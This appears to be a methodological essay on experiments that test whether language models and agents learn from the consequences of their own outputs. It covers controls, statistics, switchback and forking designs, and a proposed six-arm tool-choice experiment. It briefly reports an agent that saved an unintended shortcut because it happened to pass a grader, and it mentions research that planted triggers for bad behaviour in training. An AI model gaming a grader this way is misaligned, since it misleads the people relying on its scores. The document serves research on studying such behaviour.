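When rewards don't depend on the outputs, the average training update is zero if the learner wrote the outputs itself, but moves the learner towards the other model's choices if another model wrote them. A researcher who trains one model on another's outputs therefore needs a comparison arm with the same outputs and shuffled rewards, to separate imitation from learning which outputs work.

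The formula also gives a reason to expect that training on self-written text will disturb a model's existing behaviour less, since the text contains no other writer's habits for the model to copy. But this protection can fail, at least under a different learning rule. The forked Atari agents used one, and they lost their skill even though their training data matched their own play at first.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

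A learner should sometimes treat its own actions differently from an expert's, because an expert's choice can reveal what the expert knows, while the learner's own choice gives it no new information about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. If it then picks a box at random and treats the pick like an expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, although its chance is one half.

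To avoid this error, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The second leaves out the term $P(a\mid\theta)$, which carries the information that an expert's choice would have given. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

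They also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability .75 and the others with probability .25. An expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that doesn't know which machine is best tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, its probability that machine 3 is the best falls from .20 to .08. If it treats the choice as an expert's, that probability rises to .33, because an expert's choice is stronger evidence for machine 3 than the loss is against it.

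The error can sustain itself. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of a model that makes it, and in two of them the model settled on an inferior machine. In one of those two, it chose the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine. Whether the model treats its actions this way matters less when the outcomes are very informative.

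The correct inference from a choice depends on who made it, and a language model can tell who made it only if something in its prompt indicates the author. Without a label, the model will draw the same conclusion from identical records of choices by two different authors, and that conclusion may be wrong for one of them.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found behaviour that resembles this error in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The model Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and could then change its answer. The second prompt either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and could include advice attributed to another model. Seeing the first answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, but it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was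 hidden. When the advice contained no information, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Its confidence in that answer was also about 21 points too high on average, compared with almost no error when the answer was hidden.

The model did more than copy the visible answer. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the replaced answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. But the main comparison varies whether an answer is visible, and a visible answer might be persuasive regardless of who gave it. Isolating the effect of authorship requires keeping the answer in the prompt and changing only the attribution.

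### "You played" and "someone else played"

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) varied the attribution in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. Claude v1.3 repeatedly chose between two slot machines, with the results of earlier visits in its prompt. In some blocks, half of the visits were its own and appeared as "you played", while the rest appeared as "someone else played". The researchers fitted a simple learning rule to its choices. If $V$ is the estimated value of a machine and $r$ is the latest reward, then

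$$V\leftarrow V+\begin{cases}\alpha^{+}(r-V) & \text{if } r>V\\ \alpha^{-}(r-V) & \text{if } r<V.\end{cases}$$

For Claude's own plays, the fitted rates were .35 for results that were better than expected and .08 for results that were worse. A result above expectation therefore changed the estimate more than four times as much as one that fell short by the same amount. For someone else's plays, a single rate for both kinds of result described the choices best.

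These plays differed in more than their labels. Someone else's plays were divided equally between the machines and didn't count towards Claude's total, whereas Claude could play the machine it preferred more often. A cleaner test would take one finished record and swap the labels, keeping every choice and reward the same.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, found that the standard method of fitting such rules attributes a bias towards good news to an unbiased Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner gives equal weight to good and bad surprises but adjusts its estimates less as evidence accumulates. If it starts by considering every win probability equally likely, its learning rates for a machine are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. It switches between machines less than a learner with a constant rate would, and a learner biased towards good news also switches less.

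This complicates another of Schubert's results. Schubert and colleagues trained idealised agents on similar tasks and found the same pattern as in Claude, including equal treatment of someone else's wins and losses. They took this as evidence that the asymmetry is rational. But agents trained this way approximate Bayesian learners, so the fitting method might have produced the asymmetry in them. Godara's result doesn't directly explain why the asymmetry disappeared for someone else's plays.

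Newer models also tend to stick with their choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), versions of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two options that were equally likely to be rewarded. They almost always chose the option called X first, and early wins led them to persist with it. This persistence doesn't establish an effect of agency, because a model might persist just as much after reading about someone else's wins.

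The effect of a label can also depend on the text it labels. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rated an action more favourably when its position in the conversation implied that it was their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. By the identical-prompt argument, this difference must come from the text or any accompanying reasoning. An experiment that puts prewritten outputs in the model's turn could therefore underestimate how much the model favours outputs it actually generated.

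### An echo from another episode

A researcher can test whether a learner uses feedback about its current output by replacing that feedback with similar feedback about an earlier output. Wu and Xiao (2026) did this in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, using pairs of small recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory between steps. At the start of an episode, each network received a number that the other could not see. To earn the full reward, both had to act correctly on both numbers, so they had to exchange messages. At each step, a network could send one token for a small penalty or stay silent.

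Each network also received an echo of its own last message, but noise replaced the echo with a random token a quarter of the time. When the researchers forced the echo to differ from the message, the sender became 23.1 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step.

Wu and Xiao trained other pairs with a *yoked echo*, in which each network received its own token from the same step of a different episode. The echo was therefore unrelated to the current message, but the mix of tokens, silences and noise stayed the same. Removing the echo, the obvious control, would have replaced this varied input with constant silence. In another condition, both networks' tokens arrived in random order, with no indication of which network had produced which.

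| Feedback during training | Pairs trained | Accuracy gained from communicating (points) | Increase in speaking after altering own token (points) | Increase after altering partner's token (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True echo | 10 | 54.2 | 23.1 | −0.1 |
| No echo | 10 | 52.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Yoked echo | 10 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Both tokens, unlabelled | 5 | 52.2 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Networks with a yoked echo communicated about as well as the others but learned to ignore the echo. The yoked token was also the network's own output, so authorship alone was not enough to make the network respond to it. The feedback had to be about the message the network had just sent.

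Even when the tokens were unlabelled, the networks responded mainly to changes in their own tokens. In the networks with a true echo, the internal memory held the intended message, which Wu and Xiao could read with perfect accuracy, so these networks had something to compare with the echo. Similarly, a language model with hidden reasoning has information about its output that the visible messages don't contain.

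The networks with a yoked echo had never received useful feedback through it, so this experiment shows which signals a learner comes to use, but not how a trained learner reacts when a useful signal stops being informative. Researchers could test either with a coding agent, by swapping test reports between runs throughout training or only in the prompt of an agent that is already trained. After patching its twentieth bug, for instance, the agent would see the report on the twentieth patch it wrote in another run, where the bugs came in a different order. The swap breaks the link between patches and reports but keeps the usual mix of passes and failures, whereas emptying the agent's memory would remove the text as well. But a report that names a function from the wrong bug would reveal the swap, so the test works best when the reports contain only "passed" or "failed".

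## What a single run can show

Suppose a researcher runs the coding agent twice on the same 200 bugs, once with its own test reports and once with swapped ones. The agent fixes 110 bugs with its own reports and 90 with the swapped ones. Each condition has 200 results but only one run, because the researcher assigned the type of report to the whole run. If the agent happened to write a misleading note early in the second run, the note could have affected every later task, and the gap of 10 percentage points might have nothing to do with the reports.

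### Two hundred results, fifty observations

Results from neighbouring tasks often resemble each other, because the bugs come from the same part of a project or because the agent is using the same notes. *Autocorrelation* measures this resemblance. Suppose the correlation is .6 between one result and the next, .36 between results two tasks apart, .216 at three, and so on. For a sequence like this, Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the variance of the average of $n$ results as

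$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\Bigl\{n+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}(n-h)\rho^h\Bigr\}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one result and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours. When $\rho$ is .6, the last fraction is 1.6/.4 = 4. The variance is therefore four times what it would be with independent results, and the 200 results carry about as much information on the average pass rate as 50 independent ones. Statisticians call 50 the *effective sample size*.

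This makes the agent's rise from 40% to 55% much less surprising. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in about three sequences out of ten, instead of one in 25.

Even an effective sample size of 50 is too generous if the question is what would happen in another run. Every result in a run shares that run's history, and the influence of an early note may never fade. If the long-run pass rate differs between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the variance of one run's average is

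$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 3 points. With 200 independent tasks, chance on individual tasks adds a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which brings the total standard deviation to 4.6. With 20,000 tasks, the total falls only to 3.0. Adding tasks makes the measurement of this run more precise, but it doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

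### Counting pairs of runs

The remedy is to repeat the whole run. The researcher makes $k$ pairs of runs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which run gets its own reports. If the kind of report makes no difference, reversing a coin toss would leave the pair's two scores unchanged and only flip the sign of their difference. A *sign-flip test* calculates the average difference for all $2^k$ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as large as the real one.

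The strongest possible result is that every pair favours the same arm. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction, so the actual combination and its mirror image are equally extreme, and the p-value cannot be lower than $2/2^k$.

| Pairs | Combinations of signs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | .25 |
| 5 | 32 | .0625 |
| 6 | 64 | .031 |
| 8 | 256 | .0078 |

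One pair cannot give a significant result on this test, however large the gap. Even five pairs that all agree do not reach the usual significance threshold of .05. Schulz's first experiment had eight pairs that all agreed, which is enough to reach it.

A single pair of runs can still be persuasive if other runs show how much scores normally vary. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, runs of identical agents differed by at most 6 points, so a 40-point gap between two similar runs would be hard to explain by chance.

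Without pairing, three runs per arm are also too few for a permutation test. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is .1. A t-test can give a lower p-value, but it assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which can't be checked with three runs per arm.

### When the tasks come in another order

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated whole runs and changed the order of the tasks. They tested Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures, and ReasoningBank, which stores lessons. They used three sets of web browser tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267), which involves business software. GPT-5-mini controlled the browser and wrote the memories. It received the true result of each attempt when it wrote them, whereas earlier work had used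 another model's judgement of success.

Earlier studies had run the tasks in order of their identification numbers, usually once. Ye and colleagues ran each condition three times, and on the first two task sets they also tried two random orders. The table gives the average percentage of tasks passed.

| Tasks and method | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
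| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena in the default order, ReasoningBank raised the score by 1.5 points, an improvement consistent with earlier work. When the tasks were shuffled, it lowered the score by an average of 4.5 points. The agent without memory starts afresh on every task, so the order doesn't affect it.

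The default order seems to have helped by placing easy tasks first. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% of those after task 150. An agent that begins with easy tasks can store some good procedures before it attempts hard ones. A researcher who used only this order might attribute the gain to the memory method alone, when the gain also depended on the task order.

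The gain of 1.5 points may not be real. A t-test on three runs per arm gave a p-value of .23. After three more runs per arm, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was .07. The drop after shuffling is more convincing. With ReasoningBank, scores fell below the baseline in five of WebArena's six task groups in the first shuffled order and in all six in the second. But there were only two shuffled orders, and shuffling VisualWebArena's tasks did not lower ReasoningBank's scores, so the size of the drop in a typical order remains uncertain.

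Ye and colleagues then read some of the memories. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance from coordinates, using the haversine formula for distances on a sphere. The estimate occasionally passed the grader, and the agent saved the method for later use. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the method came up in later tasks. The agent had arguably learned from a consequence of its own output, but it had learned an unintended shortcut, and the timing was due to chance.

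Other lessons recommended programming interfaces the agent could not use, or asking for confirmation from a user when there was none. The score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order, and by 1.1 points in the second, when the model was given the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and clearer instructions as it wrote memories. Both scores were still below the 54.8% scored without memory, so poor instructions explain only part of the problem.

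Memory also seemed to make runs less alike. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group. But three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. Some of the largest increases came from SCUBA's 158 administrator tasks, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points without memory and 2.1 and 1.6 with the two memory methods. The agent without memory was so inconsistent on these tasks that chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 2.3. Its three runs probably had such similar scores by luck, in which case the memory methods added no visible variation there.

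Not all self-improvement methods vary this much. *RRSI* (2026) describes a search that improves an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Scores from two complete searches differed by at most 0.6 points on eight of nine task sets, and by at most 1.8 on the ninth. The choice of test tasks affected scores more than the course of the search did. Two searches are too few to measure the variation well, but these two showed no gaps as large as those on GitLab.

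### Faults that a rising curve can hide

The grader can drift during a run, just as the environment can, for example if it is a language model that its provider updates partway through. To prevent this, the researcher can save every answer and have one fixed version of the grader score them all at the end, in random order and without showing which arm produced each one. Running the arms side by side also exposes both to the same changes in websites, tools and test servers.

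When a researcher chooses tasks or moments because of poor results, regression to the mean can produce an improvement. In three attempts without memory, Ye and colleagues' agent passed 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once and 43.3% every time, so its results varied on 22.1%. For any two of the attempts, the agent would fail about a third of these tasks on the first and pass them on the second. That is 7.4% of all tasks, or about 16% of those it failed on the first attempt. Retesting the agent only on its failures would therefore show a gain of about 16 percentage points without any learning. The same effect happens when a developer turns on a memory system just after an unusually bad week.

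A plot of the best score so far can never fall, and it can rise even if the agent learns nothing. If an agent's scores vary independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 3, its expected best score is 54.6 after ten attempts and 57.5 after a hundred. Song and colleagues accounted for this by comparing the agent's best score with the best score from the same number of independent attempts.

Choosing which run to report creates a similar illusion. If a method has no effect, ten independent comparisons still have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. Reporting only the best run in one of Mao and colleagues' groups of 16, for example, would have greatly exaggerated the gain from random rewards. Reporting every run would reveal this kind of selection, and so would registering the analysis in advance, as Nakayashiki did.

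### Switching the contingency on and off

A researcher who can do only one run can still randomise within it. For example, they could divide the 200 bugs into ten blocks of 20 and randomly choose five to be "on" blocks, in which the agent receives its own test results. In the other five, the "off" blocks, it receives results from another run. Psychologists call an experiment that applies and then withdraws a treatment a *reversal design*. Economists and technology companies call a similar design a *switchback experiment*.

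There are 252 ways to choose five blocks out of ten. After the run, the researcher calculates the difference in average pass rate between the on and off blocks, then recalculates it for every possible schedule, keeping the results fixed. If the actual schedule gives the largest difference, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about .004. Drift and autocorrelation can make a real effect harder to detect, but they don't invalidate the test, because if the treatment has no effect, the same bugs and drift would have produced the same results under any schedule.

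How low the p-value can go depends on the number of blocks, not the number of tasks. Liu and Zhong give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two prices on 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000. This gives only 20 independent assignments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that the precision of the estimate also depends on the number of assignments. Strictly alternating on and off would be much worse than assigning blocks at random, because even if a coin decides which comes first, there are only two possible schedules, so the p-value cannot be lower than .5.

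This design assumes that a treatment has no effect after it ends. Any effect that continues into a later block is called *carry-over*. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), William Cochran first discussed this risk formally in 1939. Carry-over is a minor problem when testing a price change but a serious one when testing learning, because useful learning is supposed to last.

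In an invented example, an agent starts with a pass rate of 40%. Each on block permanently raises the rate by 2 points, starting with the next block, and off blocks change nothing. The run has five on blocks, so the agent gains 10 points by the end. Those blocks have zero, one, two, three and four on blocks before them, so their average pass rate is always 44%. An off block has an average of 2.5 on blocks before it, so the off blocks average 45% over all possible schedules. On average, the agent does worse in the blocks where it receives its own results, even though it learns only from those results.

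If carry-over is temporary, the researcher can discard the beginning of each block. Liu and Zhong combine blocks into longer sections, keep only those in which the treatment never changed, and discard the beginning of each. This can leave very little usable data. In one of their simulations, the company had 300 blocks of 1,000 requests and assumed that effects could last for 5,000 requests. Each section then needed six blocks, and on average fewer than two of the 50 sections were usable. There was a 98% chance of having fewer than five, the minimum for a one-sided p-value below .05. Liu and Zhong also provide a test for carry-over, but warn that if it finds none, it may just have been too weak to detect it.

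When learning is permanent, its effects carry over into every later block. The researcher can instead measure how much the agent changes during each block, by giving it a short test without feedback before and after. In the invented example, every on block produces a gain of 2 points and every off block produces none, so the randomisation test works again. The randomisation test would still mislead if one block affected how much the agent learned in later ones. Schulz's contingent copies learned a new task faster, which suggests this can happen.

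Another option is to erase the agent's notes, or restore its weights, after every block. That removes the carry-over, but each block then becomes a separate short run, so the experiment can't show learning that builds up over 200 tasks.

### Staggered starts

A researcher can start the treatment at different times for different behaviours instead of switching it on and off. Suppose the coding agent meets five kinds of bug throughout the run, such as errors in dates, database queries and file permissions. At first, all its reports are swapped. Then, at each of five points, the agent begins to receive true reports for one more kind of bug, with the order chosen at random. If true reports help, the pass rate for each kind should start to rise after its true reports begin, while the kinds still waiting show no such rise. The comparison still works if the learning is permanent. Five kinds of bug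 have 120 possible orders, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/120, or about .008.

Suppose the pass rate for date bugs rises from 30% to 50% after true reports begin, while that for bugs still waiting rises from 30% to 38%. The estimated effect is

$$(50-30)-(38-30)=12\text{ points}.$$

This calculation is called *difference-in-differences*. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses it to measure how much a language model memorises from its training text. It compares how the model's performance changes over several saved versions on text used in training and on text held back. The estimate requires that performance on both kinds of text would have changed similarly if neither had been used in training, and that a text does not affect performance before the model trains on it.

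Because the staggered reports start in random order, it is reasonable to assume similar trends on average, although the five kinds of bug may still differ considerably in a single run. A bigger problem is that what the model learns from date bugs might also help it with database bugs. The pass rate for database bugs would then rise before their own true reports began, and the calculation would underestimate the effect.

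### Many behaviours in one run

With more behaviours, a researcher can choose at random, before training, which ones will affect the reward, and keep that assignment for the whole run. In a larger version of Schulz's button game, a model might learn in 40 rooms, each with its own correct button. In 20 rooms chosen at random, rewards depend on which button the model presses. In the other 20, it receives the same number of rewards, but at random. After training, the researcher compares how often the model chooses the correct button in each group. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20 rooms, so the number of possible assignments no longer limits how small the p-value can be.

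Privacy researchers already use a similar method. *Differential privacy* guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Checking this guarantee by adding and removing one record used to require hundreds of training runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to check it with a single run.

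They toss a separate coin for each of many special training examples to decide whether to include it. After training, they give each example a score for how likely it seems that the model trained on it. They guess that the highest-scoring examples were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest. Ignoring the allowance for exceptions, the number of correct guesses out of $r$ should be no higher than a binomial distribution with success probability

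$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

would produce. For example, if an auditor makes 100 guesses and 80 are correct, they can conclude with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.95. In a real test on an image classifier, Steinke and colleagues showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.8, while the mathematical analysis guaranteed only that it was no more than 4.

The method works with only one model because the researchers randomise many examples independently. However, a valid lower bound can be far below the true value. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) identifies three reasons: the program may expose only a few of the records, it may expose them only rarely, or the effects of different records may interfere with one another.

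Their example of interference is a program that reports only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Changing any entry changes the answer, so each entry has the largest possible effect. But if a separate coin toss sets each entry in a single run, an auditor who sees the answer can guess any particular entry no better than chance, and so can't detect any of these effects.

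Rare effects would be just as easy to miss in a test of learning. If one run in 16 improves greatly, as happened with one of Mao and colleagues' models, a researcher who does only one run will usually miss the improvement, however many behaviours they randomise.

Interference between behaviours can also distort the button experiment. Suppose contingent rewards raise accuracy by 10 points in their own rooms, and the model learns something general that raises it by 8 points in the others. The comparison shows an effect of only 2 points. Now suppose contingent rewards raise accuracy by 5 points in their own rooms, but this learning makes the model forget what it learned in the others, where accuracy falls by 5 points. The comparison shows 10 points, although average accuracy hasn't changed. The randomisation test still rarely gives a false alarm if contingency has no effect in any room, but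 the difference between the groups no longer measures how much contingent rewards help.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, developed a way to check for interference between experiments before a large run. They trained language models from scratch with ten experiments in the same run, including invented facts, planted triggers for bad behaviour and test questions leaked into the training data. The experiments are independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not the others are present. To test this, they briefly continued training a saved version of a model separately for each experiment, with that experiment's data making up about 1% of the training data. After each continuation, they measured the outcomes of all the experiments.

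No significant interference appeared among the ten experiments. But in the same test on standard sets of exam questions, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The rooms in a button game or the kinds of bug in a project may be more like these two exams than like ten unrelated experiments. A short test can also miss interference that takes longer to develop, so finding none is some evidence against interference but does not rule it out.

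### Copies of a saved checkpoint

A researcher can also create real repetitions without starting each run from the beginning, by stopping a run, saving its state and making several copies, or *forks*. Forking the coding agent into 16 copies after task 100 gives eight pairs. The researcher can then toss a coin for each pair to decide which copy continues with true reports, and use the sign-flip test. Each pair needs its own random seed (the number that determines the random choices), or all eight pairs might produce the same result. The saved state has to include the notes and project files and, for a model in training, the weights and optimizer state.

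Forking avoids repeating the shared part of the run. If the fork comes 90% of the way through a training run, eight pairs need 0.9 + (16 × 0.1) = 2.5 runs' worth of training, instead of 16. For agents with frozen weights, repeating the whole run may be affordable anyway. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for one run of GPT-5-mini through all 812 WebArena tasks without memory, so eight pairs would cost roughly $400, plus a little for the memories.

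Forking a run repeats only what happens after the copies are made. If the agent saved the haversine shortcut at task 30, all 16 copies inherit it. The eight pairs then show how true reports affect an agent that has the shortcut, and the effect might differ for an agent without it. Forking from several independent runs solves this problem, but the sample size is then the number of runs. Schulz trained three pairs from each of eight new starting checkpoints, so his 24 pairs had only eight independent starting points.

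### How far a result extends

An experiment can support general claims only about the things it varied.

| What the researcher repeats or randomises | What the result applies to |
|---|---|
| Blocks or behaviours within one run | That run, with its history and task order |
| Forks of one checkpoint | Other continuations from that checkpoint |
| Complete runs in one task order | New runs in the same order |
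| Complete runs, each in a new random order | New orders of the same tasks |
| Complete runs with newly sampled tasks | Similar tasks from the same source |
| All of these with several models | Other models, if those tested are typical |

A well-randomised single run can show that outcomes that depended on the model's outputs made a difference at least once. That refutes a claim that a model cannot learn from the consequences of its outputs, but it is not enough to estimate how much the next run will improve.

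The table also shows how to allocate a limited number of runs. Ye and colleagues' six shuffled runs of ReasoningBank on WebArena used two orders, three times each. Using six different orders would have given a better estimate of the effect of a typical order with the same number of runs, but made it harder to separate the effect of order from other variation between runs.

A run's result also depends on which tasks were sampled. *RRSI* estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its test set and comparing both arms on the same draw. It draws whole tasks rather than individual attempts because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, and counting them as independent would make the estimate look too precise.

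Ye and colleagues repeated part of the WebArena experiment with GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Pro to see whether their findings held for other models. In the default order, ReasoningBank lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.1 points and raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 2.0. In the first shuffled order, both models scored lower with memory than without it, by 3.6 points and about 1 point respectively. Memory did not consistently increase the variation between runs for either model. The harm from shuffling is therefore not limited to GPT-5-mini, though the increase in variation may be.

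## A complete experiment, arm by arm

This section describes a hypothetical experiment to test whether a language model with frozen weights can learn from the outcomes of its own choices. The numbers are design choices or examples, not results. The task is simple enough for the experiment to include a separate comparison for each main rival explanation.

An agent has to deliver 80 reports, choosing one of two tools, Velk or Dorrim, for each. One tool works with probability .8 and the other with probability .4. A coin toss at the start of each run decides which is better, and after 40 reports the two probabilities swap without warning. Each report adds a line to the prompt with the tool's name and the word "succeeded" or "failed".

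According to the instructions, either tool may become more or less reliable at any time. Without that statement, an agent could reasonably ignore the reversal, because if it had used both tools equally throughout the run, each would have worked 60% of the time overall.

In each half of the run, the software chooses the tool for 20 of the 40 reports, ten for each tool, and the agent chooses for the other 20. If the agent made every choice, it might hardly try one of the tools. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, two options had the same reward rate, but at the least random setting each of the three models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% or more of its runs. If an agent never uses Dorrim, its record can't be used to calculate ΔP (the difference between the tools' success rates).

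The agent can make only one tool call per report, so it can't succeed by trying one tool after another. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools and changed which group worked without telling them. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its tasks, but only a quarter of its calls went to that group.

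### Choices on new reports

After the 40th and 80th reports, the researcher makes 20 copies of the session and asks each copy which tool it would use for a new report. Half of the questions list Velk first. The copies never learn whether their choices worked, and their answers don't enter the original record. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of choices that go to the better tool at each test, the score for the run is

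$$S=\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}.$$

An agent that always picks Velk gets 100% on one test and 0% on the other, so it averages 50%. An agent that always picks the first tool on the list also averages 50%, as does one that learns which tool is better and never changes its choice. Because all three get the same average, the researcher should also report the score on each test. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for evidence that behaviour changes after a shift while the parameters stay fixed.

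With only two tools, an agent that relearns each tool's reliability behaves much like one that infers the reliabilities have swapped. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) distinguishes the two using several made-up words, each of which calls for a left or right response. Once every correct response has reversed, an agent that infers the switch from one error can respond correctly to words it hasn't seen since the change. The two-tool experiment could make the same distinction by using several kinds of report, some of which work better with Velk and others with Dorrim.

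### Rules the model cannot already know

Real tool names could suggest an answer. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models favour some tools over equivalent ones, and suggested that training on human preferences may contribute by rewarding certain styles of wording. Nakayashiki used invented names, checked them against a word list and gave the two tools in each task names that started with different letters. He also balanced which tool came first, and dropped one test after a pilot because it had measured the effect of the tools' order instead of the effect of the lesson.

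A model may still treat some invented names as more trustworthy than others. With random assignment, this preference helps as often as it hurts across runs. The reversal also ensures that, within each run, the preference helps on one side of the switch and hurts on the other.

Learn2Play Bench, a set of 20 text games by Li and colleagues, uses unfamiliar rules in much richer tasks. Some rules contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, hard work doesn't earn a promotion, but taking a co-worker's lunch brings one closer. A model that relied on what it already knew would do badly, so recall is a poor explanation for any improvement.

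Ten games repeat the same situation in every episode, and the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the same rules. Agents play ten episodes of each of the five hardest games and five episodes of each of the others. They run three trials, starting each with an empty memory. The games respond predictably to each action and calculate scores automatically, on a scale where 100 is a known or estimated reference score.

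Li and colleagues tested 11 models with OpenCode, a program that gives a model a command line and files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and its scores rose by 23.0 points between early and late episodes. Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points, although its average was only 51.1. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 and gained 9.2 points.

To see whether agents had learned a rule or just a particular situation, Li and colleagues also ran the ten changing games with the same situation in every episode. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the situation stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed, while Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51. Much of what Sonnet 5 learned apparently didn't carry over to new situations. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three episodes, even though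 the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position.

Summaries of experience sometimes made learning worse. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, after one combination failed, an agent wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With Kimi K3, putting the full record in the prompt beat every method that condensed it, but with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods scored slightly higher on average. The two-tool experiment therefore keeps the raw record in the prompt, so that a bad summary can't stop the agent from learning what it otherwise could.

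The best human player on each game averaged a peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5. But Li and colleagues chose that player from 21 to 30 people by the same peak score, which favours the humans. The average across all human players was 43.6.

Learn2Play gives good evidence that agents can learn new rules while they play. But none of its conditions pairs an agent's actions with results from another episode, so it doesn't test whether this learning requires results that depend on the agent's own actions.

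### Six arms

The two-tool experiment has six arms, each with its own score.

| Arm | What the agent experiences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Own outcomes | Its own choices and their true results | $S_{\text{own}}$ |
| Replayed outcomes | Its own choices, with the results that the own-outcomes agent got on the same reports | $S_{\text{replay}}$ |
| Another agent's record | The own-outcomes agent's choices and true results, with the label "another agent" | $S_{\text{other}}$ |
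| No outcomes | Its own choices, each followed by "result not shown" | $S_{\text{blank}}$ |
| Reliabilities stated | No attempts, but the current success rate of each tool | $S_{\text{told}}$ |
| No history | Only the instructions and the test question | $S_{\text{none}}$ |

Each comparison tests a different explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation that a clear positive difference removes |
|---|---|
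| $S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{none}}$ | The agent would have chosen as well without any experience |
| $S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{blank}}$ | Repetition, or text about earlier attempts, was enough |
| $S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{replay}}$ | The same successes would have helped as much whatever the agent chose |
| $S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{other}}$ | The same record would have helped as much as another agent's |
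| $S_{\text{replay}}-S_{\text{blank}}$ | Outcomes that ignore the agent's choices cannot improve its score |
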